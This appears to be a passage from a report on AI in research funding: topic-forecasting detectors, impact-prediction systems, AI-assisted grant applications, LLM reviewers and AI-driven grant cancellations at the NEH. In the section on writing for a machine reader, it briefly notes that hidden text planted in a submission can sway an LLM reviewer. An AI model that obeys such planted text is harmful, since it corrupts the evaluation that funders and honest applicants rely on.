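Gracia's protocol makes a forecast checkable by fixing everything in advance. On 30 June of some year $Y$, the forecaster freezes a list of exactly twenty topics, along with the larger pool of candidates they came from. The length is fixed because a forecaster who could keep adding topics would eventually include a success. Let $n_y$ be the number of papers on a topic in year $y$. The topic is a success if

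$$n_{Y+3} \ge 3\,n_{Y-1} \quad\text{and}\quad n_{Y+3} \ge 100$$

and a failure if $n_{Y+3} \le 0.7\,n_{Y-1}$. Anything in between counts as neither.

Gracia applied this to PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical papers. The typical topic there grows by 18% over the period. Only 1.4% of topics succeed, and 9.4% fail. Loxyn's detector narrows the topics to a pool of candidates that are much more likely to succeed than the rest, so Gracia compares its lists with random draws from that pool. The lists for 2017 to 2022 had 120 places in total.

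| How the 120 places were filled | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Topics with the fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |
| Random draw from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The detector | 85 | 3 |
| Best possible | 114 | – |

Burst detection is a public method from 2002 that looks for sudden jumps in how often a topic appears. The success rate rises from 1.4% among all topics to 22% among the detector's candidates and 71% on its lists, so choosing the candidates raises the rate by a larger factor than ranking them does. For commercial reasons, Gracia doesn't publish the methods for choosing and ranking candidates, and says little about the detector except that it relies on counting and uses no language model. The 85 successes cover only 59 different topics, because a topic can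 appear in several years.

Gracia developed the detector over several months while knowing which topics had succeeded, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. To test how much luck could explain, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best score from all the simpler statistics tried along the way. That score never exceeded 47 successes. This rules out a lucky choice among those statistics, but the test doesn't account for the repeated adjustments to the detector itself. In one earlier comparison, choosing a method after seeing its score added six successes. One revision accidentally used data from after the forecast date on the decline of COVID-19 research, and it did much worse once Gracia removed those data.

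The rule also makes success easier by counting growth that occurred before the date of the list. It measures growth from the year before the list, but the detector uses papers up to the middle of the following year. If a topic is already appearing at twice the previous year's rate by June, it needs to grow by only another 50% to succeed. Gracia tried nine variants of the rule, and the detector found at least 2.5 times as many successes as chance under all of them. None of the variants counts only growth after the date of the list, which would be a harder test.

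Gracia has begun a fair test by making six new lists and recording a digital fingerprint of each in the Bitcoin blockchain, so that any later change to a list can be detected. Only two of the lists come from exactly the program that scored 85. The first uses papers up to June 2025, and Gracia will judge it in early 2029. The second uses papers up to June 2026 and will be judged in early 2030. The second is the cleaner test because Gracia sealed it three months after its cut-off date, compared with fifteen months for the first.

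If the detector stays as accurate as it has been, it would get about 14 of the 20 topics on each list right, while random picks would get four or five. Random picks would get nine or more right about 2% of the time, or somewhat more often if related topics rise together. One list is therefore enough to show whether the detector beats chance, but not to measure its accuracy precisely.

### The comparison with eight funders

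Gracia also used the past results to compare how well the detector and funders pick growing topics, covering eight funders in Europe and the United States, including the NIH, UKRI and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. For each funder, Gracia searched the text of its grants for the names of the detector's candidate topics and took those named in the most grants, up to twenty a year. Between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics succeeded, depending on the funder, compared with 70.8% of the detector's choices and 22.3% of random ones.

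Gracia doesn't claim that the detector is two or three times as good as the funders. The comparison gives that result at face value, but it has several problems.

Counting grants favours large topics, because a topic that appears in many grants is likely to be big already. A big literature hardly ever triples, so the largest topics in PubMed produced no successes in six years. When Gracia counted only grants from the previous 24 months, UKRI's success rate rose from 35.8% to 44.2%. Choosing the topics on which each funder's spending was growing fastest would be fairer still.

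Burst detection, a simple method from 2002, filled 37.5% of its places with successes, more than any funder in the main comparison, even though it had to choose from all topics rather than the detector's richer pool. The most likely explanation is that funders aren't trying to pick topics that are about to boom. They also pay for work on diseases that stay important for decades without any surge in papers.

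Matching by name also introduces errors, because a grant may describe a topic in other words or use an older name. Wellcome, for example, funded work on *Clostridium difficile* before microbiologists renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*. At first, 11 successful topics seemed to have been on the detector's list before UKRI funded them, but only three remained after Gracia searched for alternative names. Gracia didn't make the same correction to the success rates, so the true rates for funders could be higher.

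More papers also don't mean better science, as one of Gracia's tests shows. Gracia checked whether the early signal in the literature had been stronger for the 109 drug molecules that survived than for the 16 that didn't. The signal separated the two groups no better than chance. A funder may be able to use this kind of detector to see that researchers are crowding into a new class of drugs, but not to predict which of the drugs will work.

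The timing is probably the most important result for funders. Of the 63 successful topic names, 56 had appeared in NIH grants before the detector listed them, typically almost five years earlier. UKRI had funded 48 of the topics before the detector listed them, typically four years earlier. After checking alternative names, Gracia found no funder for which the detector had reliably identified new topics first. This fits the Canadian panel's expectation that AI would be better at spotting existing trends than emerging opportunities. Such a detector could help a funder decide which of its fields to expand, but it would seldom have identified a field that the NIH didn't already support.

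### Forecasts that make themselves come true

If the money came first, it may have caused some of the growth, since grants pay for the research that produces papers. The detector may partly be picking up the effects of funders' earlier decisions, which would make it a poor guide to what would grow without that money.

Gracia's data can't settle this. Candidate topics named in at least one NIH grant succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 20.2% for all candidates, so being funded made little visible difference. But Gracia counted a topic as funded after a single grant and didn't use the amounts of money, so a topic with one small grant went into the same group as a topic with a national programme behind it.

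The problem would get worse if funders acted on the forecasts. Suppose a topic has 50 papers a year and would reach 110 without help, short of the 150 needed for the forecast to be correct. A funder sees it on a list of emerging topics and starts ten projects, each producing four papers a year. The topic reaches 150 and the forecast appears correct, but only because of the funding. Meanwhile, topics missing from the list may lose money and shrink, which makes it look right to have left them out. Retraining the system on these results would reinforce the forecasts that helped produce them.

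A funder could separate the accuracy of its forecasts from the effect of its funding by giving extra money to a random twenty of forty forecast topics. The other twenty would show how accurate the forecasts were without the extra money, and the difference between the groups would show the money's effect. The funder would have to keep the list secret until the experiment ended, because researchers also move towards topics they expect to be popular.

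Gracia's sealed lists have this advantage, since outsiders can't act on a list they haven't seen. But Loxyn sells lists from its detector, and its customers could improve the results by investing heavily in the same topics before 2029. A few customers are unlikely to triple the literature on a topic, though.

### Predicting citations and patents

Other systems forecast the impact of single papers or grants. In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021), Weis and Jacobson introduced DELPHI, which looks for important biotechnology papers. In *MIRAI* (2026), Li and Jacobson trained a successor for other sciences on almost 3 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. In *Funding the Frontier* (2025), Wang, Qian and colleagues started from grants instead, and linked 7 million of them to papers, patents,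 clinical trials, policy documents and news.

| System | What it reads | What it predicts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELPHI | Citations and networks around a published paper | Top 5% for influence after five years | Found 19 of 20 major biotechnologies |
| Funding the Frontier | A grant's abstract | Whether the grant leads to a patent, trial, policy document or news story | Better than guessing for every type of outcome |
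| MIRAI | A paper's title, abstract and date | Citations and influence over five years | Rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.47 |

DELPHI and MIRAI define a paper's influence by its position in the citation network. A citation from a much-cited paper counts for more than one from a rarely cited paper.

DELPHI uses machine learning to predict which research will have a high impact, based on how ideas spread. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* explains that when two papers have equal numbers of citations, the more important one tends to reach readers outside its own community. DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as a simple citation count did, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that the count would have missed. It sometimes identified an important paper within a year of publication.

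DELPHI identified 19 of 20 technologies that experts already knew had succeeded. This shows that it rarely misses a famous success, but the test did not measure how many other papers it wrongly flags. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications*, an article in a Swiss research magazine, presented the result more or less as 95% accuracy. Weis and Jacobson also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5% by 2023. Anyone with the citation data could now check those predictions.

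Horizons collected objections from other scientists. Daniel Koch of King's College London complained that a system built on citations optimises "scientific self-reference". Andreas Bender expected it to carry academic biases into the future, and Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo did not want software like this to analyse her Hispanic-sounding name for a funding decision. DELPHI's measures include the networks of a paper's authors, so researchers in well-connected laboratories could start with an advantage. Weis told MIT News that the models must not simply learn to reward famous institutions and heavily cited authors. In a separate statement, Weis and Jacobson recommended backing several unrelated groups in each field, all with high predicted impact, instead of just one.

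MIRAI avoids the author problem by leaving out names and institutions. Like the Swiss software that matches proposals with reviewers, it converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers. A neural network then turns those numbers and the date into a forecast. Li and Jacobson trained it only on what was known at the start of 2021, then compared its forecasts for papers from the following months with the citations those papers had five years later.

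A correlation of 0.62 is high for research evaluation, but some of it must come from differences in citation rates between fields. Papers on machine learning get far more citations than papers on pure mathematics, and Li and Jacobson didn't adjust for field. If field alone explained 20% of the variation in citations, and MIRAI's predictions fully captured those differences, its correlation within a field would be about 0.48. Funders mostly compare proposals within a field, so the lower number would be more relevant to them.

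MIRAI also beat two LLMs, GPT-4o and Hermes 3. On papers from early 2024, its forecasts of two-year citations had a correlation of 0.58 with the real counts, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for the LLMs. Li and Jacobson had to use old models because a newer one's training data might have included the papers' later citations. The comparison still suggests that a small model trained for one job can beat a large general-purpose model that is only given instructions.

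Their test closest to grant selection used ideas for research that nobody had done. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 ideas at a time by combining an influential old paper with a recent one, and MIRAI picked the idea with the highest predicted impact. Another LLM, GPT-5.4, preferred MIRAI's pick to an unselected idea in 48% of 300 trials and preferred the unselected idea in 36%. It rated MIRAI's picks as more significant and a little clearer, but no more novel or technically sound. When it compared MIRAI's picks with Haiku's, it preferred Haiku's 62% of the time and MIRAI's 22%.

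No person judged these ideas, and two LLMs may share the same biases. Still, it makes sense that a system trained on citations would detect topics people care about but miss flaws in the method. A funder that used MIRAI to rank proposals would need a separate check on whether the research could work.

### What a grant abstract can predict

Funding the Frontier is the only one of the three that starts from grants, so it is closest to what a funder needs. For each category of patent, Wang and colleagues trained a model to distinguish grants that had led to such a patent from an equal number that had led to no patent. They used 80% of the grants for training and the rest for testing. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a random grant with a patent above a random one without, so guessing would give 50%.

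This test is easier than a funder's real task, partly because real grants don't divide equally into successes and failures. Suppose 2% of grants lead to a certain kind of patent, and a model correctly classifies 80% of both the successes and the failures. Out of 10,000 grants, it would flag 160 that lead to a patent and 1,960 that don't, so only 7.5% of the flagged grants would succeed. That is almost four times the base rate, which could be useful for drawing up a reading list.

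The model's predictions may also depend more on a grant's subject than on its quality. It is easy to guess that a project on battery materials is more likely to produce a battery patent than one on coral reefs, but a funder would want to know which of two battery projects will produce one. Wang and colleagues could test this by comparing each successful grant with an unsuccessful one on the same topic from the same year.

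Their data also miss some successes. An investor who tried the system pointed out that many patents don't name the grant that paid for the research. The model then treats a productive grant as an example of failure.

Users were still enthusiastic. An official at a US funding agency said the system would let people like him scan for suitable topics and researchers "instead of passively waiting for proposals". The investor looked at current grants that the system expected to affect clinical trials on Alzheimer's disease. Many of these were about patients' social lives and daily living, whereas past successful grants had mostly been about the disease itself. He wondered whether his firm should look into combining treatment with social support. That may be a good idea, but the forecasts were already influencing his thinking about where to invest before any of them had come true.

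A more basic problem with using DELPHI and MIRAI to choose proposals is that methods like these can predict a paper's impact only once the research is finished, long after someone had the idea, as *Forecasting high-impact research topics* (2024) points out. They are better suited to deciding whom to approach with money for the next step.

### Imperial's search for climate inventions

Several universities now search their published papers for research with practical uses. *Can AI Predict the Commercial Value of the Next Scientific Breakthrough?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes Scientifiq.ai, a public tool that estimates how likely a paper is to produce economic value for companies. The *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) scores papers from the University of Western Australia by how closely they resemble research behind patents.

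Imperial College London has gone further and offered researchers money. According to Science's *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, an AI tool picked out the work of Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh who engineers bacteria to turn disposable cutlery into acetone. In March 2025 she got an unexpected email from Imperial promising £35,000 for her research.

*Lessons learned* (Alhadeff and Waite, 2026) reports that Imperial invited the researchers behind the highest-scoring papers to apply to the Climate Solutions Catalyst, a five-month support programme. Experts in the field then assessed the applications, and three teams won £35,000 each. Alhadeff and Waite work on the programme.

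Quilodrán-Casas, who led the development of the tool, ALMa, explains how it works in *Unearthing the soul of climate innovation* (2025). The team started with green catalysis, the search for cleaner ways to drive chemical reactions. It collected about 3,000 abstracts, plus some papers already known to be good, and sorted them into promising inventions, irrelevant papers and background reading such as reviews. People labelled some by hand, an LLM labelled the rest, and the team corrected the LLM's mistakes.

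The team trained a small model on these labels and used it to sort about 7,000 abstracts from 13 British universities. The model also predicted whether a patent had cited each paper. The team then used an LLM to answer fixed questions about each of the promising ones, such as how developed the technology was, how much it could reduce emissions and whether British industry could use it. They combined the answers into a score. Using the small model first kept costs down and made it easy to change the criteria without rerunning the LLM on everything.

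Waite, who is not a specialist in catalysis, reviewed papers by hand at the same time. The software and Waite each chose 160 papers, and the 83 on both lists became the shortlist. The team left out the most senior professors, tracked down 50 researchers and emailed them.

Requiring agreement probably made the shortlist more reliable, but it also excluded the 77 papers that only the software had chosen. The software was supposed to find papers like these, which a human search would have missed. Imperial could have sent a sample of them to the experts to see whether any were good.

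According to Alhadeff and Waite, the search found many promising researchers who had never tried to commercialise their work, including some outside Oxford, Cambridge and London. They believe these people wouldn't have answered an open call. All three winning teams had inventions that were still far from the market, at technology readiness levels 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale. The teams changed their plans to meet potential customers' needs and found further funding through the programme's events.

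This evidence is encouraging but thin. The programme had only three teams and no comparison group, and the organisers assessed it themselves. It also introduced the prize, the mentoring and the tool together, so the teams' progress doesn't show that the tool chose well. Imperial could test this by adding randomly chosen catalysis papers to the next shortlist without telling the experts which they are. If the experts rate the tool's choices no higher than the random ones, the tool isn't adding much.

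Unlike an AI reviewer, a search like this can also reduce the time researchers spend on failed proposals, because the funder approaches 50 people instead of inviting everyone to apply. A smaller search is feasible without software. Quilodrán-Casas estimates that a person could read 10,000 abstracts in a little over 130 hours, or three to four working weeks. Software becomes essential only when the search covers hundreds of thousands of papers.

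### Research that pays off late

In 1971 Kjell Kleppe and colleagues described the essentials of a method for copying DNA, but hardly anyone followed it up. Kary Mullis independently developed a similar idea in 1983, and it became the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which laboratories now use every day. A system that scored papers by their influence after five years would have rated Kleppe's unimportant.

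All these forecasts have short deadlines. Gracia's is three years after the date of the list, and DELPHI and MIRAI forecast five years ahead. Funding the Frontier trains on grants that have had at least the average time needed to file a patent, so some of its newest "failures" are probably slow successes. The deadline affects what the systems learn as well as how they are judged, because a model trained on slow successes labeled as failures learns to give similar work a low score.

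When Gracia extended the wait from three years to four, the detector's advantage over chance fell from 3.1 times to 2.5 times, because more of the randomly chosen topics had time to grow. Some of the topics the detector passed over did grow, but later. Nobody knows how much further the advantage would fall after ten or twenty years.

Other valuable work, such as advising a government in person or training good students, leaves little record. A negative result may save several laboratories from repeating a failed experiment, but they have little reason to cite it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their policy documents and news stories come mostly from English-language sources, so their system is likely to underrate research that matters mainly to people who speak other languages.

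The harm from these omissions depends on how a funder uses the forecast. If Imperial's tool misses a good paper, the paper's author can still apply for grants in the usual way. If a funder used the same score to reject applications, the author would lose a chance that the old system offered. An error rate that is acceptable when searching for new candidates can therefore be too high for rejecting applications.

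Money for such searches will often come from open competitions. A small transfer probably does little harm, because it displaces proposals near the funding line, where reviewers can barely tell stronger proposals from weaker ones. A large transfer would displace proposals that reviewers clearly prefer, and would take money from subjects whose value doesn't show up within five years.

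## When applicants use AI too

Researchers now use LLMs to draft and polish their grant applications, which makes applying easier and changes what a human or AI evaluator can learn from a written proposal. The clearest example so far is probably the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay early-career researchers to work abroad.

### Record numbers and bunched scores

Applications to the programme rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025, and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, as the news service Science|Business reported in *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. The 2026 call drew 21,627 applications, more than any other call in 40 years of EU research programmes, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). The original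 budget would have paid for about 1,600 of them, or 7%. In October the Commission added money for more than 700 extra researchers, spread over two years and two programmes.

Reviewers mark each proposal out of 100, and it needs at least 70 to be considered for funding. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula report that only about 5% of proposals fell short in the 2025 call, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Official figures in *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*, by the programme's German contact point, NKS MSC, are similar, with 1,000 of 16,836 proposals (about 6%) scoring below 70. In seven of the eight subject panels, applicants needed between 96.4 and 97 points to win a fellowship within Europe. Excellence counts for half the marks, so a physicist who lost more than 6% of the marks for excellence would have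 missed out even with full marks on everything else.

The cutoffs are high partly because a funder that can pay for only 9% of proposals has to set a higher bar than one that can pay for 16%. The fall in the share of proposals that failed is harder to explain. If the 2024 applicants had all reapplied and received the same scores, and every additional applicant had passed, about 12% would still have failed in 2025, but only 6% did. Either weaker applicants improved their proposals or didn't apply, or reviewers scored more generously.

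Bulla and Mikula connect the change with the spread of LLMs, but the timing fits only loosely. Munger's essay on their results, *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, describes the scores as extremely consistent from 2018 to 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 2023 and 2024 calls should have shown some effect. Perhaps AI became good enough, or common enough, only in 2025. But that year the Commission also introduced a new format for evaluation reports, with a separate assessment of each aspect of a proposal, which can change how reviewers score. The jump is strong circumstantial evidence that the system is broken, though Munger calls it "open-and-shut". The Commission could strengthen the evidence by slipping some 2023 proposals into a new round and seeing how reviewers score them now.

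### How much of the growth is due to AI

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected application numbers from 12 funders in six countries. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, with growth of about a third from 2024 to 2025. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, but they say in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how the changes are linked to AI.

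The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the Marie Curie fellowships. Applicants to both could use the same chatbots, so most of that difference must have other causes. One is politics. Science|Business pointed out in *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* that the EU was advertising the Marie Curie fellowships around the world while the US cut science funding and tightened immigration. About half of the 2025 applications, a larger share than before, came from researchers based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025).

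Rules and budgets also affect application numbers and success rates. In October 2026 the ERC's Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than a year earlier. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) explains that the ERC had just opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their PhD. Previously, applicants had to be two to seven years past it. The ERC had also cut the number of grants from 421 to 373, which alone would have lowered the success rate from 8.8% to 7.8% if applications had stayed at the previous year's level. The extra applications lowered it further, to 4.8%.

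At UKRI, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That period began before ChatGPT existed, and the fall in grants reduced the success rate slightly more than the rise in applications did. Growth can also slow abruptly. Applications for the ERC's senior researchers' grants rose by about 31% in 2025 but only 3.9% in 2026 (ERC, 2026).

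AI is still likely to be part of the explanation. The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, told reporters that LLMs let applicants write and format proposals much faster. MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) reports that bids for the EU's doctoral training networks rose by 20% in 2026 to a record 1,939. These bids come from groups of institutions, not from individuals hoping to move to Europe. But nobody can yet say whether AI accounts for a tenth of the growth or most of it.

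### What a polished proposal used to signal

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan includes grant proposals among 50 examples of institutions that depended on a task being tedious. Writing a good proposal took weeks, so people who doubted their idea or their chances often didn't apply. A clear, complete proposal was also a sign that the applicant had thought the project through. An LLM can now make a proposal clear even when the applicant hasn't done that thinking.

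A simple model shows what happens to the number of applications. Suppose a funder offers $A$ awards, each worth $V$ days of work to an applicant, and a proposal takes $c$ days to write. If everyone has the same chance, people keep applying until the expected gain no longer covers the effort, which happens at

$$N = \frac{AV}{c}$$

applications. With 1,600 fellowships worth 100 days each and proposals that take 10 days, that is 16,000 applications. If AI cuts the writing to 5 days, it is 32,000. The applicants together still spend 160,000 days writing, so they save nothing as a group, and the reviewers have twice as much to read. In reality the supply of eligible researchers would limit the growth, and some people would apply for other reasons.

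Applicants' use of AI can also make reviews less informative. Rees and Wilsdon argued at a seminar, reported in RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, that AI raises the "quality floor" of proposals but not the ceiling. A review reliability of 0.6 is within the range for the Norwegian funders. If AI halved the spread of the real differences that reviewers can see, and their random disagreements stayed the same size, that reliability would fall to 0.27. Restoring it to 0.6 would take four times as many reviewers per proposal, at a time when there are also more proposals to review.

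Whether this matters depends on which differences disappear. Polished writing was also a sign of having English as a first language, or a university with a good grants office. If AI removes only those advantages, scores become less spread out, but the funder loses no information it should use and the competition becomes fairer. The funder does lose useful information when a chatbot supplies a plausible work plan and list of risks for a project the applicant hasn't thought about, because a reader can no longer easily tell that applicant from one who has. Most of the UK applicants surveyed by Pollitt and colleagues said writing had sharpened their thinking, and applicants who delegate the writing may lose that benefit too.

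### AI-assisted proposals at the NIH and NSF

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI-assisted proposals succeed. The team, at Northwestern University, obtained about 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF proposals from two large American universities, covering 2021 to 2025 and including the rejected ones, which researchers rarely get to see. They also used the public abstracts of 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards.

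To detect AI use, the study compared word frequencies in abstracts from 2021, before LLMs were in wide use, with those in LLM-rewritten versions of the same abstracts. It then estimated which mixture of the two best matched each new abstract. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of rewritten ones and 2% of those in a new batch of text, then about a quarter of the new sentences look LLM-modified. The actual method combines many words. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023, and abstracts split into two groups, one with almost no affected sentences and another with around 10–15%.

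The main comparisons are between proposals by the same researcher, one with low AI use (the 25th percentile) and one with high use (the 75th).

| Outcome associated with higher AI use | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
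| Publications from funded projects | About 5% more | No significant difference |
| Highly cited publications | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four percentage points would mean one extra award for every 25 proposals. The difference between the agencies is uncertain, because the NSF sample was less than half the size of the NIH sample and may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may favour safe projects that produce a steady flow of papers, and that LLMs help applicants fit that template, but they call this speculation. As far as they know, both agencies use human reviewers, so the NIH result would not be explained by AI reviewers favouring proposals written with AI.

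Distinctiveness here means how far an abstract is, in topic and content, from everything the agency funded the year before. The AI-assisted projects seem to be closer to past awards in substance as well as in wording. To test whether LLM rewriting alone could explain the drop in distinctiveness, the team measured the 2021 abstracts before and after an LLM rewrote them, and found almost no change.

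All of these results are correlations. Comparing researchers with themselves removes fixed differences in talent or style, but a researcher may choose to use AI more on a routine project than on a daring one. The routine project would then be less distinctive, and perhaps easier to fund, even if AI had no effect on it. The method also detects AI use only from traces in abstracts, so it misses anyone who got the idea from a chatbot and wrote it up by hand. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving some applicants help from an LLM and comparing what they propose.

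### Writing for a machine reader

If the evaluator is an LLM, applicants can tailor their proposals to what it scores highly. Whether LLMs favor machine-written text is still in dispute. In the test by Liu and colleagues, AI reviewers scored AI-written research plans higher, but senior researchers did not. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for whole papers. Its AI reviewer scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of same-topic pairs and the human one higher in 26%, while human judges did not favor the machine-written papers. An LLM had predicted the results in those papers without running any experiments, so the reviewer was ranking made-up findings above real ones. The reviewer also marked down human papers that discussed subjects such as risk or fairness.

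Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences. At first they saw the same favouritism. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and gave AI-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher. But the AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards all weak papers. The favouritism disappeared once the researchers controlled for paper quality.

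These results are compatible because Sharma and colleagues mostly studied people who had some help from an LLM, while the other two tests had an LLM judge alone. The leniency is still a problem for funders, because reviews written entirely by an LLM gave scores so close together that they failed to separate good papers from bad. If a funder used AI to review AI-written proposals, both the proposals and the reviews could narrow the range of scores.

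Applicants can also cheat outright. Several teams have shown that planting text in a paper, even text invisible to human readers, can sway an LLM's review. Funders can strip out hidden text and punish applicants who plant it. They can't as easily stop an applicant from asking a similar model to score many drafts and submitting the one with the highest score. Suppose the standard deviation of scores between rewordings of one proposal is half that between different proposals. The best of 20 drafts would then score 0.93 between-proposal standard deviations above that proposal's usual level, which would lift an average project into the top 18% without any change to the science.

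Keeping the model secret would help less than it might seem, because the Swedish fellowship test suggested that different models have some of the same preferences. *Prestige over merit* (2025) also cites evidence that LLM reviewers penalise papers for admitting their limitations, so applicants may learn to hide weak points, which would make their proposals worse for any reader.

### Whom each response would favour

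In July 2025 the NIH said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work. Such a ban favours applicants who break it quietly and those who can pay a human writer. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce". Detection works much better on thousands of abstracts together than on one. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest proposals could have flagged up to 170 honest Marie Curie applicants in 2025. The NSF instead encourages applicants to disclose AI use, which is easier to defend but depends on them telling the truth.

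Limiting how often researchers can apply does reduce the number of applications. Under the ERC's rules for 2027, a researcher can normally submit only one proposal, and can win each type of early- and mid-career grant only once, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 work programme*. Applications for Starting Grants still rose by 60% under these rules, because so many more people had become eligible. The ERC also tried to make applicants with low scores wait longer before reapplying, but Munger writes that it retreated after protests. Waiting is much harder for someone on a short contract than for a professor with a permanent job. It can also ruin a project: Munger had proposed a study of political influencers a month before the 2024 US election, and says that the idea is now "completely spoiled". If scores near the top are mostly noise, a long wait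 also penalises applicants who were just unlucky.

Rees and Wilsdon would rather judge the researchers and their past work, with AI helping to profile and shortlist them. A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, but judging by it favours people who have already had funding. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants whose review scores put them just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it. Better research made possible by the first grant did not explain the gap, which arose partly because the unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards. Judging by track record would treat that early luck as evidence of merit. Rees and Wilsdon recognise the danger and suggest setting money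 aside for disadvantaged groups. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for people with a good question but no data yet, which seems a better fit for a scheme like the Marie Curie fellowships, where most applicants have had little time to build a record.

Interviews test whether applicants understand their own projects, which reviewers can no longer tell from a polished proposal. They also take fairly little time. Interviewing 3,200 candidates for 1,600 fellowships, for half an hour with three interviewers, would take 4,800 hours, compared with about 130,000 hours for three two-hour reviews of each of the 21,627 proposals. But interviews favour confident people who speak good English, and someone still has to choose the 3,200, presumably from their written proposals.

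Bulla and Mikula think funders should consider lotteries. A partial lottery helps sound applicants who aren't well known, but disadvantages the few who are outstanding. It also needs a threshold that excludes some applicants. In 2025, a draw among all the Marie Curie proposals that scored 70 or more would have included 94% of those evaluated and given each a 10% chance. Munger points out that people respond to a lottery by buying more tickets, so a funder would also need to limit entries.

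Of these responses, only AI review can easily scale with the number of applications. It favours applicants who write in a style the model scores highly and can test many drafts. If applications include names, the model may also favour famous applicants. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which LLM reviewers favoured elite institutions and well-known authors. Before relying on such a model, a funder could have another LLM rewrite a sample of old proposals without changing the science, then have the review model score both versions. The model is judging the writing if the rewrite typically changes a proposal's score by as much as the gap between funded and rejected proposals.

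## US agencies that used AI to cancel grants and screen applicants

Funders can also use AI to decide who gets research money without judging the research. In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to look for political themes in grants that the government had already awarded after peer review. They cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In 2026, two other departments used AI to look for researchers' links to foreign adversaries.

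The NEH case is unusually well documented because organisations of scholars and writers sued. The government at first produced 27 documents, which contained nothing about ChatGPT or how the grants were chosen. After a judge ordered it to look again, it handed over about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs used these records and sworn testimony in a motion filed on 6 March 2026, as the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains. On 7 May the judge, Colleen McMahon of the federal court in New York, ruled in their favour. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the cancellations happened.

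### How ChatGPT's answers became cancellations

Outside experts normally review applications to the NEH, staff make recommendations, and a council of private citizens advises the chair, who has followed its advice more than 90% of the time. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, and in each case the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

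In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to treat people fairly and include groups that have faced discrimination. The orders also covered environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each award made since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for these themes.

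On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created. Neither had managed grants or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and made a spreadsheet with the categories "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that the staff had rated not applicable. He submitted the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and included a brief explanation. The resulting spreadsheet has 1,162 rows. Fox didn't give ChatGPT the applications or the reviewers' comments, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read them. He also didn't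 define DEI, and admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

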